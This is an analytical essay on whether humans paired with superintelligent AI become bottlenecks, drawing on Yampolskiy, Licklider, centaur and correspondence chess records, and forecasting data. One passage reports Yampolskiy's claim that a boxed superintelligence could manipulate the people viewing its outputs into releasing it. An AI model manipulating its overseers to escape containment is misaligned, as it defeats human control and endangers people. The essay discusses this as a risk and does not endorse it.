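# Whether a human linked to superintelligent AI would become a bottleneck

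## The argument that the human becomes the bottleneck

A human–AI pair is a person and an AI system working together to produce one result, as when a radiologist reads scans with a diagnostic program or a programmer directs a coding assistant. Some people hope that such pairs will let humans keep up with superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The link could be a screen and keyboard, or a brain–computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. The main argument against this hope is that the AI keeps improving over time and the brain does not, so the person becomes a bottleneck, the part that limits the speed or quality of the whole, and eventually loses any say in the pair's decisions.

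In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) makes this argument in two sentences, at the end of a list of ways people might control an AI. He illustrates the list with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, the car's model of the passenger suggests that they need a restroom, so it drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because a workout would do the passenger good. Each step moves more of the decision from the passenger to the car.

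The last item on the list is a cyborg, in which human and AI form a single entity, apparently without the human handing anything over. Yampolskiy accepts that cyborgs may have advantages while the added AI is narrow. But as AI improves and the brain stays the same, he argues, "the human component will become nothing but a bottleneck". The human then stops sharing control, "either explicitly or at least implicitly", because they cannot keep up and have nothing of value to offer a superintelligent partner.

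Spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The ability of AI systems keeps growing.
2. The ability of the human brain stays the same.
3. Past some gap in ability, the human adds nothing to the joint result.
4. The human still costs time.
5. Whoever drops the human wins against whoever keeps the pair together.
6. So the human drops out.

An experimenter could in principle test the claims about ability, contribution and time on a given task. The claim that whoever drops the human wins is about incentives, so it depends on who competes with whom, what they compete for, and what the rules allow. Yampolskiy does not state this step, but the blogger niplav (2021) argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that AI-only systems may outcompete human-AI pairs.

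niplav also describes how the bottleneck moves. While the AI is weaker than the person, the AI limits the pair. Once it passes human ability in most of what the task requires, the person does. Some invented figures show how this can happen without any change in the person. Suppose that an AI needs 60 minutes for a piece of work and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it. The job takes 70 minutes, and leaving the person out would make it only about 17 per cent faster. Now let the AI become a hundred times faster. The job takes 10.6 minutes, of which the person accounts for 94 per cent, and leaving the person out would make it almost 18 times faster. The reviewer works exactly as well as before, but the reward for removing the reviewer has exploded.

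The argument depends mostly on the premise that the human "adds nothing", which doesn't follow from the machine's being better. A weaker partner who makes different mistakes can still catch some of the stronger partner's. Yampolskiy put the requirement more carefully in a June 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He said that both parts of a lasting hybrid must contribute something. He thought that humans still did, being "more capable in many ways" at the time, and that a link to AI would make him superhuman for a while, but that he would later become a "biological bottleneck".

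Fridman objected that having little use "is a different thing than a bottleneck". The human might remain, like the appendix in the body. Yampolskiy answered that the human's presence would waste energy, and Fridman replied that humans use rather little of it. Fridman's logic is right. Nobody has a reason to remove a useless part that does no harm, so the argument requires both that the human adds nothing and that keeping the human has a drawback. Wasted energy is a weak candidate for that drawback, and lost time is a much better one, at least wherever the machine has to wait for the human.

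The exchange also leaves open who would remove the human. Yampolskiy's 2024 wording points to the AI system itself, and niplav's version relies on competitors, but an employer who pays for both the human and the AI could also do it. The distinction matters because an employer may have every reason to take an employee out of the process, while a person who owns the AI and uses it for private ends may prefer to wait ten minutes and make the final decision. The human can also be removed without being locked out, which is probably the best reading of "implicitly". If a reviewer still clicks "approve" but can no longer follow what the proposal contains, the machine is already making the decision.

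Yampolskiy meant the argument for an extreme case. His 2020 paper deliberately concentrates on the worst one, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and in September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification to expect something "a million times smarter" than people. He does not object to narrow tools or to implants for disabled people. In the 2024 conversation, though, he acknowledged that the gap might be closer to a factor of five, and said that any lasting advantage would be enough to dominate. That may be true, but it is much less obvious that such an advantage would make the human's contribution worthless.

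### Earlier versions

The idea that the partnership between people and computers will end is as old as the idea of the partnership itself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close coupling of the two, which he compared to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it and depends on it for food. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He proposed that computers do this preparatory work and leave people to interpret the results.

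Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" and claimed only that there would first be "a fairly long interim" in which the two made the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He had already seen how such a partnership might end in some large control systems of his day, where the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped" and mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

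He also noticed that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he proposed that many users share it. Sharing avoids wasting the machine's time, but it doesn't help any one person finish sooner, because the work is still limited by how fast that person thinks.

By 2001 the worry was whether humans could keep pace with computers. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) covered an interview that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave to the German magazine *Focus*, and led with his view that humans would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering. The report had been translated from English into German and back. The website KurzweilAI.net asked Hawking for his original words, and *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) reported them, with a different emphasis. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would be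 slow, because one has to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He said the urgent need was for "direct connections to the brain", so that computers could add to human intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had by then replied to the press version in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He dismissed genetic engineering, arguing that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons and that no change to DNA would close the gap. He supported connecting brains to computers, which he called "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", but he expected the connection to keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. After that, he wrote, a hybrid brain would be 99.999…% nonbiological and the biological portion "pretty trivial",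 a point he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Kurzweil, one of the best-known advocates of merging, accepted nearly the same premise as Yampolskiy but was not troubled by it. He regarded the machine part as a product of human thought and therefore as the next step of the same civilisation. He still wants the connection. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a company developing brain–computer interfaces, and Fortune (2026) reported that he called external devices such as smartphones a barrier that slows access to AI.

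Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains, drew the opposite conclusion from similar arithmetic. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) wrote that a grain of sugar has trillions of times more potential computing capacity than a human brain. He imagined a mother adding such a grain to her baby's brain. The child would then spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts, and the mother would in effect have killed her baby, leaving an "artilect in human disguise" (an "artilect" is his word for a godlike artificial intellect). In a later paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, he estimated the brain's capacity at about 10^16 bit operations a second and a hand-held artilect's at 10^40, which would make the human share smaller still.

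De Garis's figures are guesses about what physics permits. Even if they are right, the share of computing capacity that is biological tells us little about how much worse the result would be without it. A ship's captain, for example, supplies none of the engine's power but decides where the ship goes. Yampolskiy knew this earlier literature, since a 2015 survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala, quoted in a comment under niplav's post, summarises both de Garis and Kurzweil. His own version of the argument improves on theirs because it is about what the human part contributes instead of how big it is.

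In a rival tradition, the person is never a partner who might fall behind. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces this tradition to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as instruments inside a system that a person controls, whereas Licklider had imagined something closer to a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman continues the tradition and denies that more automation has to mean less control. A digital camera automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture, because the photographer can judge the result. Tong hopes that AI can become an internal part of a person's thinking, so that there is a single agent and no second party to overtake the first. But even if that internal part finishes in a millisecond, the person still has to understand and endorse what it produces, at the speed of a brain.

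### What a person can still contribute

Licklider expected the human partner to remember that somebody did relevant work in 1947 and roughly which journal published it. A computer without a network constantly needed this kind of help, because it could get information about the world and act on it only through a person. Someone had to find the information and type it in, then read the computer's advice and carry it out.

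With an internet connection, an AI no longer needs a person to act for it in a large class of tasks. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps by itself using software and the internet, can look up the journal, write to its editor, order the materials and run the analysis. Whoever sets up the system then chooses whether to route these steps through a person. Safety researchers have considered deliberately running a dangerous AI in an environment isolated from the internet, as one would with a computer virus, which they call boxing. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that boxing gains time but will not work in the long run, because people have to look at the outputs, and a sufficiently capable system could use that contact to manipulate them into letting it out.

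Access to information and to levers of action is one of five things that a human might bring to a pair:

- Judgement. The person sees or knows something that the AI gets wrong, or handles the rare case that nobody foresaw. Licklider considered the rare cases one of the operator's most important functions.
- Access to the world. The person fetches facts that no connected computer holds, and does physical work that the AI has no machinery for.
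- Choice of goals. The person decides what the work is for. Licklider assigned this to humans "of course, at least in the early years".
- Checking. The person examines what the AI produced and rejects what is bad.
- Legal authority. The person holds the licence, the signature or the office without which an act has no legal force.

Human judgement, checking and access to the world don't all lose value in the same way. Judgement and checking depend on how the person's ability compares with the machine's, so a widening gap threatens both. Checking may last longer, since recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. But niplav points out that a very advanced system may work with increasingly alien abstractions, which someone must first translate into human concepts. That translation takes time, and the checker has to trust it. Access to the world depends on connections and robots.

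Setting goals and holding legal authority hardly depend on ability. A restaurant customer can be a worse cook than everyone in the kitchen and still order dinner. For these two contributions, the argument applies only if people will give them up or the choice will become meaningless, and a machine's superior intelligence does not establish either. In Yampolskiy's example of delegated control, where the car drives to the gym unasked, people have given up the choice of goals.

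### Two kinds of bottleneck

In ordinary life, being a bottleneck is often an advantage because it gives a person power. If a building project cannot go ahead without one inspector's signature, the inspector can delay it, attach conditions to it or stop it. The same is true of a human in the loop, a person whose input or approval a process needs in order to continue, as long as the process has no way around them. Their power grows with the value of what they can hold up.

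If the person can be bypassed, the same delay becomes a reason to remove them. When a firm's software pauses for a reviewer and the firm can switch the pause off in a settings menu, it has a stronger reason to do so each time the software gets faster. Whether the delay gives the person power or leads to their removal therefore depends on whether a bypass exists and who is allowed to authorize it.

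In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, wages before artificial general intelligence (AGI) reflect how scarce the skills for bottleneck tasks are. With AGI, computing resources can perform all economically valuable work. As these resources expand, the economy automates every bottleneck task, while people may keep some supplementary ones. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, most human work would survive because it is not important enough to bother replacing.

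That result supports only half of Yampolskiy's conclusion. People lose exactly the positions on which everything else depends, but nobody needs to remove them from the others. The forecast is an economic version of Fridman's comparison to the appendix. It also assumes that computing can do all valuable work, so that every bottleneck has a technical way around it. A legal requirement is a different kind of obstacle because it applies even when a machine could do the job perfectly well.

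A far weaker partner might also have something to offer because of opportunity costs. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's model by comparing humans with ants, and argue that even a vastly superior AI has opportunity costs, so it might gain from exchange with the ants. Suppose an AI can write 100 letters or 100 proofs in an hour, and a person 10 letters or one proof. Although the AI is better at both, if the person spends an hour on letters, the AI saves six minutes and can write ten more proofs.

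The reasoning holds only if handing over the letters takes less than the six minutes saved and the proofs don't have to wait for the letters. Two parties who trade can meet both conditions, but a pair producing one joint result step by step often cannot, because the next step has to wait for the person. In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce the human's work, and labour's share of national income falls to zero. Opportunity costs may therefore keep people employed alongside a superintelligence, but they give no reason to include people in its decisions.

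### Measuring what the human adds

Whether a pair works depends on what one compares it with. On some task, let H be the human's score alone, A the AI's score alone, and P the pair's score, where higher is better.

- Augmentation means that the pair beats the human alone: P is greater than H.
- Synergy means that the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone: P is greater than the larger of H and A.
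- The human's marginal contribution is P minus A, or how much the result would worsen if the human were taken out.

If the human alone scores 70, the AI alone 90 and the pair 82, there is augmentation of 12 points but no synergy, and the human's marginal contribution is minus 8. A company that tested its staff only with and without the AI would see the 12-point gain but not the 8-point loss. Evidence of augmentation therefore cannot refute the bottleneck argument. As the AI improves, the pair's lead over the unaided human may grow even while the pair falls further behind the AI alone.

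The largest body of evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect and combine published experiments in which people worked with generative AI. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations to put results from different tests on one scale. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI pairs outperformed humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a gain of 0.64 on the first measure and a shortfall of 0.23 on the second, mostly with older kinds of AI and in an almost entirely different set of studies.

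The average of minus 0.35 combines cases where the AI was better than the human with cases where the human was better. In the latter, a negative figure means that the AI made the human worse, so the average doesn't measure only how much humans hold back AI. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between them. Still, one result fits the argument well. Pairs beat unaided humans by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger than the human, but not where the human was stronger. Much of the benefit of pairing therefore seems to come from giving people access to something better than they are.

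Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy where the human and AI handled different sub-tasks than where they did not, which fits the bottleneck argument less well. They call this finding exploratory, since experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways too, but it suggests that the loss depends on how people and machines share the work as well as on how far apart they are in ability.

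## Chess: from human–computer teams to engines alone

Chess has the longest competitive record of human–AI pairs. It begins in 1998, a year after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and continues today in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any software. The most important software is the engine, a program that searches possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and recommends a move. In 1998 engines were roughly as strong as the best players. They are now far stronger, so the record covers pairs in which the engine kept improving while the human did not.

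### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Kasparov thought that people and computers had opposite strengths and might do better together. He first tried this in 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010). Each player had a PC beside the board, with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess and hoped for the highest level of play ever seen. The games fell well short of that, partly because the players had little time to consult the computer.

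A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they finished 3–3. The Independent reported that each won two games and drew two, and that Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games is a very small sample, but his explanation makes sense because a calculating aid helps the weaker calculator more. The match doesn't show whether either man improved on his engine, because no engine played alone.

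Freestyle chess came closer to testing that. In 2005 Playchess.com ran a tournament open to any combination of people and computers, one of eight events in the PAL/CSS series, which ran until 2008. According to Kasparov, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters with better equipment.

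Kasparov drew an often repeated lesson that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The team had shown synergy, in the sense used earlier, and the amateurs contributed their skill in getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

This was one tournament, played when engines and top players were still close in strength. Kasparov had tied matches with two commercial programs in 2003. The lesson also offers humans less security than it seems to, because a process is easier to replace than knowledge of chess. To replace that knowledge, a programmer would have had to reproduce a grandmaster's understanding, but anyone who can write down the steps of a process can try to automate them.

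### What the humans did, and what took over

The people in these teams chose openings, settled disagreements between engines, and directed the search by telling an engine which moves to examine.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, described how he worked with an engine. Before a game, he searched the opponent's earlier games for variations that nobody had tested properly. During the game, he played out the engine's plans, went back to look for alternatives, and had it analyse moves that he had not considered and it had not suggested. Sometimes he opened a notepad and worked through all the pawn moves, then the knight moves, then the bishop moves. He said that a player who only copied the engine's moves could reach a decent rating but would not get to the top.

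The best documented case of a human directing the search comes from Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship. In 2017 he met Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, and on move 12 played a bishop move that seems to lose a piece, because Black can trap a white knight four moves later. White can then sacrifice a bishop next to the black king and win by force. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, reported that engines rejected the move for days, but showed that it won once he made them analyse the position after the sacrifice. He suspected that they were dropping lines that looked lost at an early stage. Edwards had reason to persist because he had written a book about that type of sacrifice.

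So the human in this pair suggested where to look, and the engine did nearly all the calculation. This worked because an engine can't examine everything, so a good hint is valuable even from a much weaker player.

Software has since taken over much of each job. For openings, players can now consult a database that evaluates every move and variation, as Edwards explained in a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). For endings, tablebases give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Engines now use neural networks to judge positions, which makes it far harder for players to find good moves that the engines overlook. Edwards placed his win over Lobanov in the "pre-neural net days" and wrote that everything had changed since. He thought the main hope left for humans might be slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure, where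 a plan can extend further ahead than the engine searches.

Computers have also taken over choosing between engines. According to the Marginal Revolution post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the human in a human–computer pair, which players called a centaur, usually added no chess judgement but decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero, each trained towards a different strategy, in one system that switches to another version when the first gets stuck. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone.

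That result supports the idea that a partner with different weaknesses is worth having, an idea that a simple formula for combining judgements expresses precisely. But it also shows that the partner does not have to be a person, so a human who offers only a second opinion competes with every program that can offer one.

### Regan's comparison

Kasparov's account of 2005 is an anecdote. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked for statistical evidence in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He set 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events against 849 by engines that had played each other in the same years. He then had Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, analyse the moves, leaving out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. A performance was one entrant's games in an event, or in a ten-game slice of a long match, with at least 100 moves. Regan used three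 measures of quality:

- Move-matching is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's own choice.
- Raw error is the average amount by which the moves fell short of the best one, in Stockfish's evaluation.
- Scaled error is the same figure adjusted for how far ahead either side is, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions.

The freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places for move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were the same size, so the teams would have taken about half the places if the groups had performed equally. On the two error measures, the teams took slightly less than half.

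The error measures probably matter more, because several moves in a position can be equally good, so a team may agree with Stockfish more often without playing any better. But the engines that beat the teams on error came mostly from one series of test matches, where they had two hours for the first 40 moves and more time after that. The teams had between 60 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The extra time may explain some of the engines' slight lead on error.

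Using an engine to judge the moves creates a further problem. Regan's first version of the study, in 2010, relied on Rybka 3, and many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so they may have scored well for agreeing with an engine closely related to their own. Stockfish 4 reduced this bias, since only an ancestor of it, under another name, existed at the time of the tournaments. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had spent. Regan argued that a quick analysis can still detect differences in quality, as a net can compare the density of particles in two bodies of water even when most of them slip through. That is a fair argument for average play, but a quick search would mark a move like Edwards's bishop move as a blunder. If the best human contributions are moves that engines wrongly reject, this method will count them against the team.

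Regan's figures therefore put the humans' marginal contribution in 2005–2008 near zero, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The series ended in 2008, so nobody recorded when engines alone overtook the teams at that speed.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

If humans still add something to engines anywhere in chess, it should be in correspondence chess. The standard rate is ten moves in 50 days, so the engine loses nothing by waiting for a person. The rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, or ICCF (2026), require all its rated events to allow computers.

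Draws have become more common in the correspondence chess world championship. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. The crosstable in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* shows that Alexander Dronov won the 29th, which ended in 2018, with three wins and no losses. Three players shared the 31st title. Edwards won two games in the 32nd, tied with three others, and took the title by a quarter of a point on tie-break.

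| Final | Years | Champion's wins minus losses | Players sharing the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 12 | 1 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 | 1 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 | 1, on tie-break |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1, through an opponent's death | 10 |

In the 33rd final, 17 players met each other once, for a total of 136 games. Tani (2025) reported the outcome in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* and called it "perhaps paradoxical". Players drew 126 of the games, and the other ten were wins over Dronov, who died in December 2023, during the tournament. He had already drawn six of his 16 games, according to the Chess.com obituary *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*. The ten opponents who had not finished their games against him each received a win and became joint world champions. ICCF has since changed the rule, and adjudicators now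 decide the unfinished games in most such cases.

The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 qualified people who wanted to play. Tani (2026) reported that by August 2026, 54 per cent of the games had ended, "unfortunately all in draws!" Together with the 33rd final, that makes about 180 games without a win at the board.

The 32nd final had 17 decisive games, but the player who finished last lost 13 of them. One of Edwards's two wins came from a clerical error, and the other was against that player. A human can evidently still lose a game by entering the wrong move but now very rarely wins one by having a better idea, so by this count the person's visible effect on the result is more often harmful than helpful.

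Even so, nobody has removed the human players from correspondence chess. A reader commenting under an article on the draws asked why it is still necessary when engines already play each other. That would be a good question for a business buying chess moves, but ICCF exists for people who like playing. Entries for the preliminary rounds of its championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026.

### Attempts to bring back decisive games

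Organisers have tried two remedies. The first changes the scoring. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) announced a tournament of 13 strong players and 78 games, starting on 15 November 2025, to test a system devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side ends with more material scores 3–1, and an equal draw scores 2–2. Nickel put the share of draws in many current tournaments at about 98 per cent, and warned that the first results would take months. A critic objected that extra material is often no advantage, and that players would avoid sacrifices.

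The second remedy changes the starting position. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running contest between engines, had already faced the same problem of too many draws and responded by starting games from unbalanced openings, where one side has an advantage it can try to convert. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announced an unrated trial of this for correspondence players. Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions of the 33rd final, was one of the two people who proposed it. The page for ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025) listed seven players and 42 games, all in progress. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), one participant welcomed a tournament in which "99% of the games will not be draws".

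Even if that prediction comes true, decisive games alone would not show skill. Each pair of opponents in the trial plays twice, swapping sides. If the favoured side wins both games, the players finish 1–1 and the opening has decided the result. Evidence of skill would be a player who regularly wins from the better position and avoids losing from the worse one.

### What the draws can and cannot show

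It is tempting to conclude from some 180 games without a win that the humans add nothing. There are two problems with this inference.

Chess may have a ceiling beyond which better play no longer improves results. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as saying that experts already agreed that proper play by both sides should lead to a draw. In his 1886 title match, 75 per cent of the games were decisive, compared with less than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, because modern players make far fewer mistakes. Once both sides play well enough to avoid losing, a human–computer team could understand a position better than its opponent and still only draw.

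Whether the lesson of chess applies to another field depends partly on whether a machine alone achieves the best possible result. When it does, a human adds nothing to the result, however good their ideas are. In work such as finding a better drug or a shorter proof, the best possible result may be far off, so the same human ideas could still improve the outcome.

The other problem is that every game in these finals is between two human–computer pairs. A draw shows that the pairs are about equally strong, but it doesn't compare either of them with an engine alone. If all 17 players contributed a lot, and about equally, the table would also consist of draws. Edwards makes essentially this argument. He thinks the games end in draws because every correspondence grandmaster has learned to handle the interplay of human and computer and has made "a mammoth investment in human time". He replied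 "let them prove it" to casual observers who think they could draw with such players by running Stockfish on a laptop.

Small advantages would also be hard to see. If a player's own ideas won one extra game in 50 on average, they would still add no wins in about 72 per cent of 16-game finals.

Players' accounts of how much hardware matters are mixed. Edwards insists that the best computers did not simply prevail, yet he runs two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he attributes Russian players' poor showing in a team event mainly to sanctions that cut them off from powerful hardware. Morrow said in 2018 that he was still using a computer from 2008. Edwards's game with Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows how small the remaining human advantage had become. He spent dozens of moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn, a plan he regarded as beyond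 the computers' horizon. Finishing it would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

### Gwern's ten-year claim

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his book *Average Is Over*. The writer Gwern Branwen called this irresponsible, arguing that it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became a liability. In the same comment, Gwern wrote that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", and in the board game Go "a year at best". *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts the comment under a heading that attributes a broader claim to Gwern, that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years.

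Gwern's estimate of ten years is about right for chess played against the clock, from León in 1998 to the last PAL/CSS event in 2008. It looks too short for correspondence chess. If Edwards is right about the Lobanov game, a human idea was still beating good engines in 2017, 19 years after León. The slower pace probably explains the extra decade, because it gave people time to find the few places where their suggestions helped. Gwern's forecast of the direction has held up much better than the number. Morrow was sure in 2018 that AlphaZero would not beat him, but he said in the same interview that a cautious player would soon be able to set up a repertoire and never lose. The next few finals largely matched that prediction.

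A commenter objected that nobody should generalise from a game with limited options and full information to all human activity. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess in just this way while it suited them. This is a good answer to Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't establish a ten-year limit for anything else. Chess engines improved quickly in part because a game gives a clear result and a program can play millions of them against itself. Most work is not like that, and ten years may be far too short for some of it. Ten years may also be too long, as Go suggests, since a new program overtook the best players there within about a year.

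### A fair test

To measure what the human adds, an experimenter would run a match between two entrants using the same engine on the same hardware. One would always play the engine's first choice. The other, a strong correspondence player, could direct the engine in any way. They would play hundreds of games from unbalanced positions, using each position twice with colours reversed. The correspondence player's lead would be the human's marginal contribution.

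The test would be more informative if a third entrant ran the same engine with a script that did what Morrow did with his notepad, working through every type of move and going back to lines the engine had rejected. If the grandmaster beat the plain engine but not the scripted one, then Kasparov was right that process matters, but a script can now carry out that process without a person.

Nobody seems to have run this test with modern engines. The freestyle tournaments let engines compete alone, but the entrants had different hardware and did not replay the same openings with colours reversed. Even a clear win for the grandmaster would apply only at correspondence speed, because a player who needed several days to find a better move would have to leave the pair in a game that allowed only a few minutes.

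## Forecasting: what a weaker partner can add

A small human contribution would show up in forecasting, where every prediction gets a numerical score, but not in a chess final where every game ends in a draw. A forecaster gives a probability to some event, such as OpenAI filing for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. People and AI systems are now about equally good at forecasting, which makes it useful for studying when a weaker judge still improves a stronger one.

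### How close people and AI are

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with AI bots in six rounds since 2024. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's answers, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the two teams against each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results of all six rounds.

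| Round | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is very weak evidence of a difference in skill, because equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance about 93 per cent of the time. Individual professionals have done somewhat better against the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

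Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which both people and machines can enter. They held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. De Neufville regards such tournaments more as exhibitions than as strict tests. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If so, some "human" entrants are really human–AI pairs, and their scores overstate what people can do unaided.

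A third comparison is more contentious. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Metaculus's comparison also supports the institute's finding, and it avoids this weakness because its professionals answer new questions each round.

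Prediction markets are much harder to match than ten professionals, because they let thousands of people correct one another for weeks. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price on some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had roughly twice the market's Brier score, a measure of error.

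### The best mixture of two estimates

Suppose that an AI and a person estimate the same quantity, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let a be the AI's typical error and h the person's, both measured as standard deviations. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always go wrong together. If the person's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets the rest, the variance of the mixture's error is

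(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

If an AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person's have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are independent, the best combined forecast gives the person's estimate a weight of 10 per cent. This reduces the variance from 1 to 0.9, because the person's errors sometimes partly cancel the AI's. A plain average of the two estimates has a variance of 2.5, two and a half times that of the AI alone. In this example, including the person's estimate reduces the variance at any weight below 20 per cent and increases it above that.

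The benefit shrinks quickly as the person's errors become more correlated with the AI's. The best weight for the person's estimate falls to zero when r equals a/h, here one third. Above that it is negative, because the person exaggerates mistakes that the AI also makes, and subtracting a little of their estimate would remove some of the shared error. At a correlation of one half, this would cut the variance by almost 4 per cent. But a team would need to know the correlation very well to do this, and few people would accept a job in which colleagues subtract their estimates.

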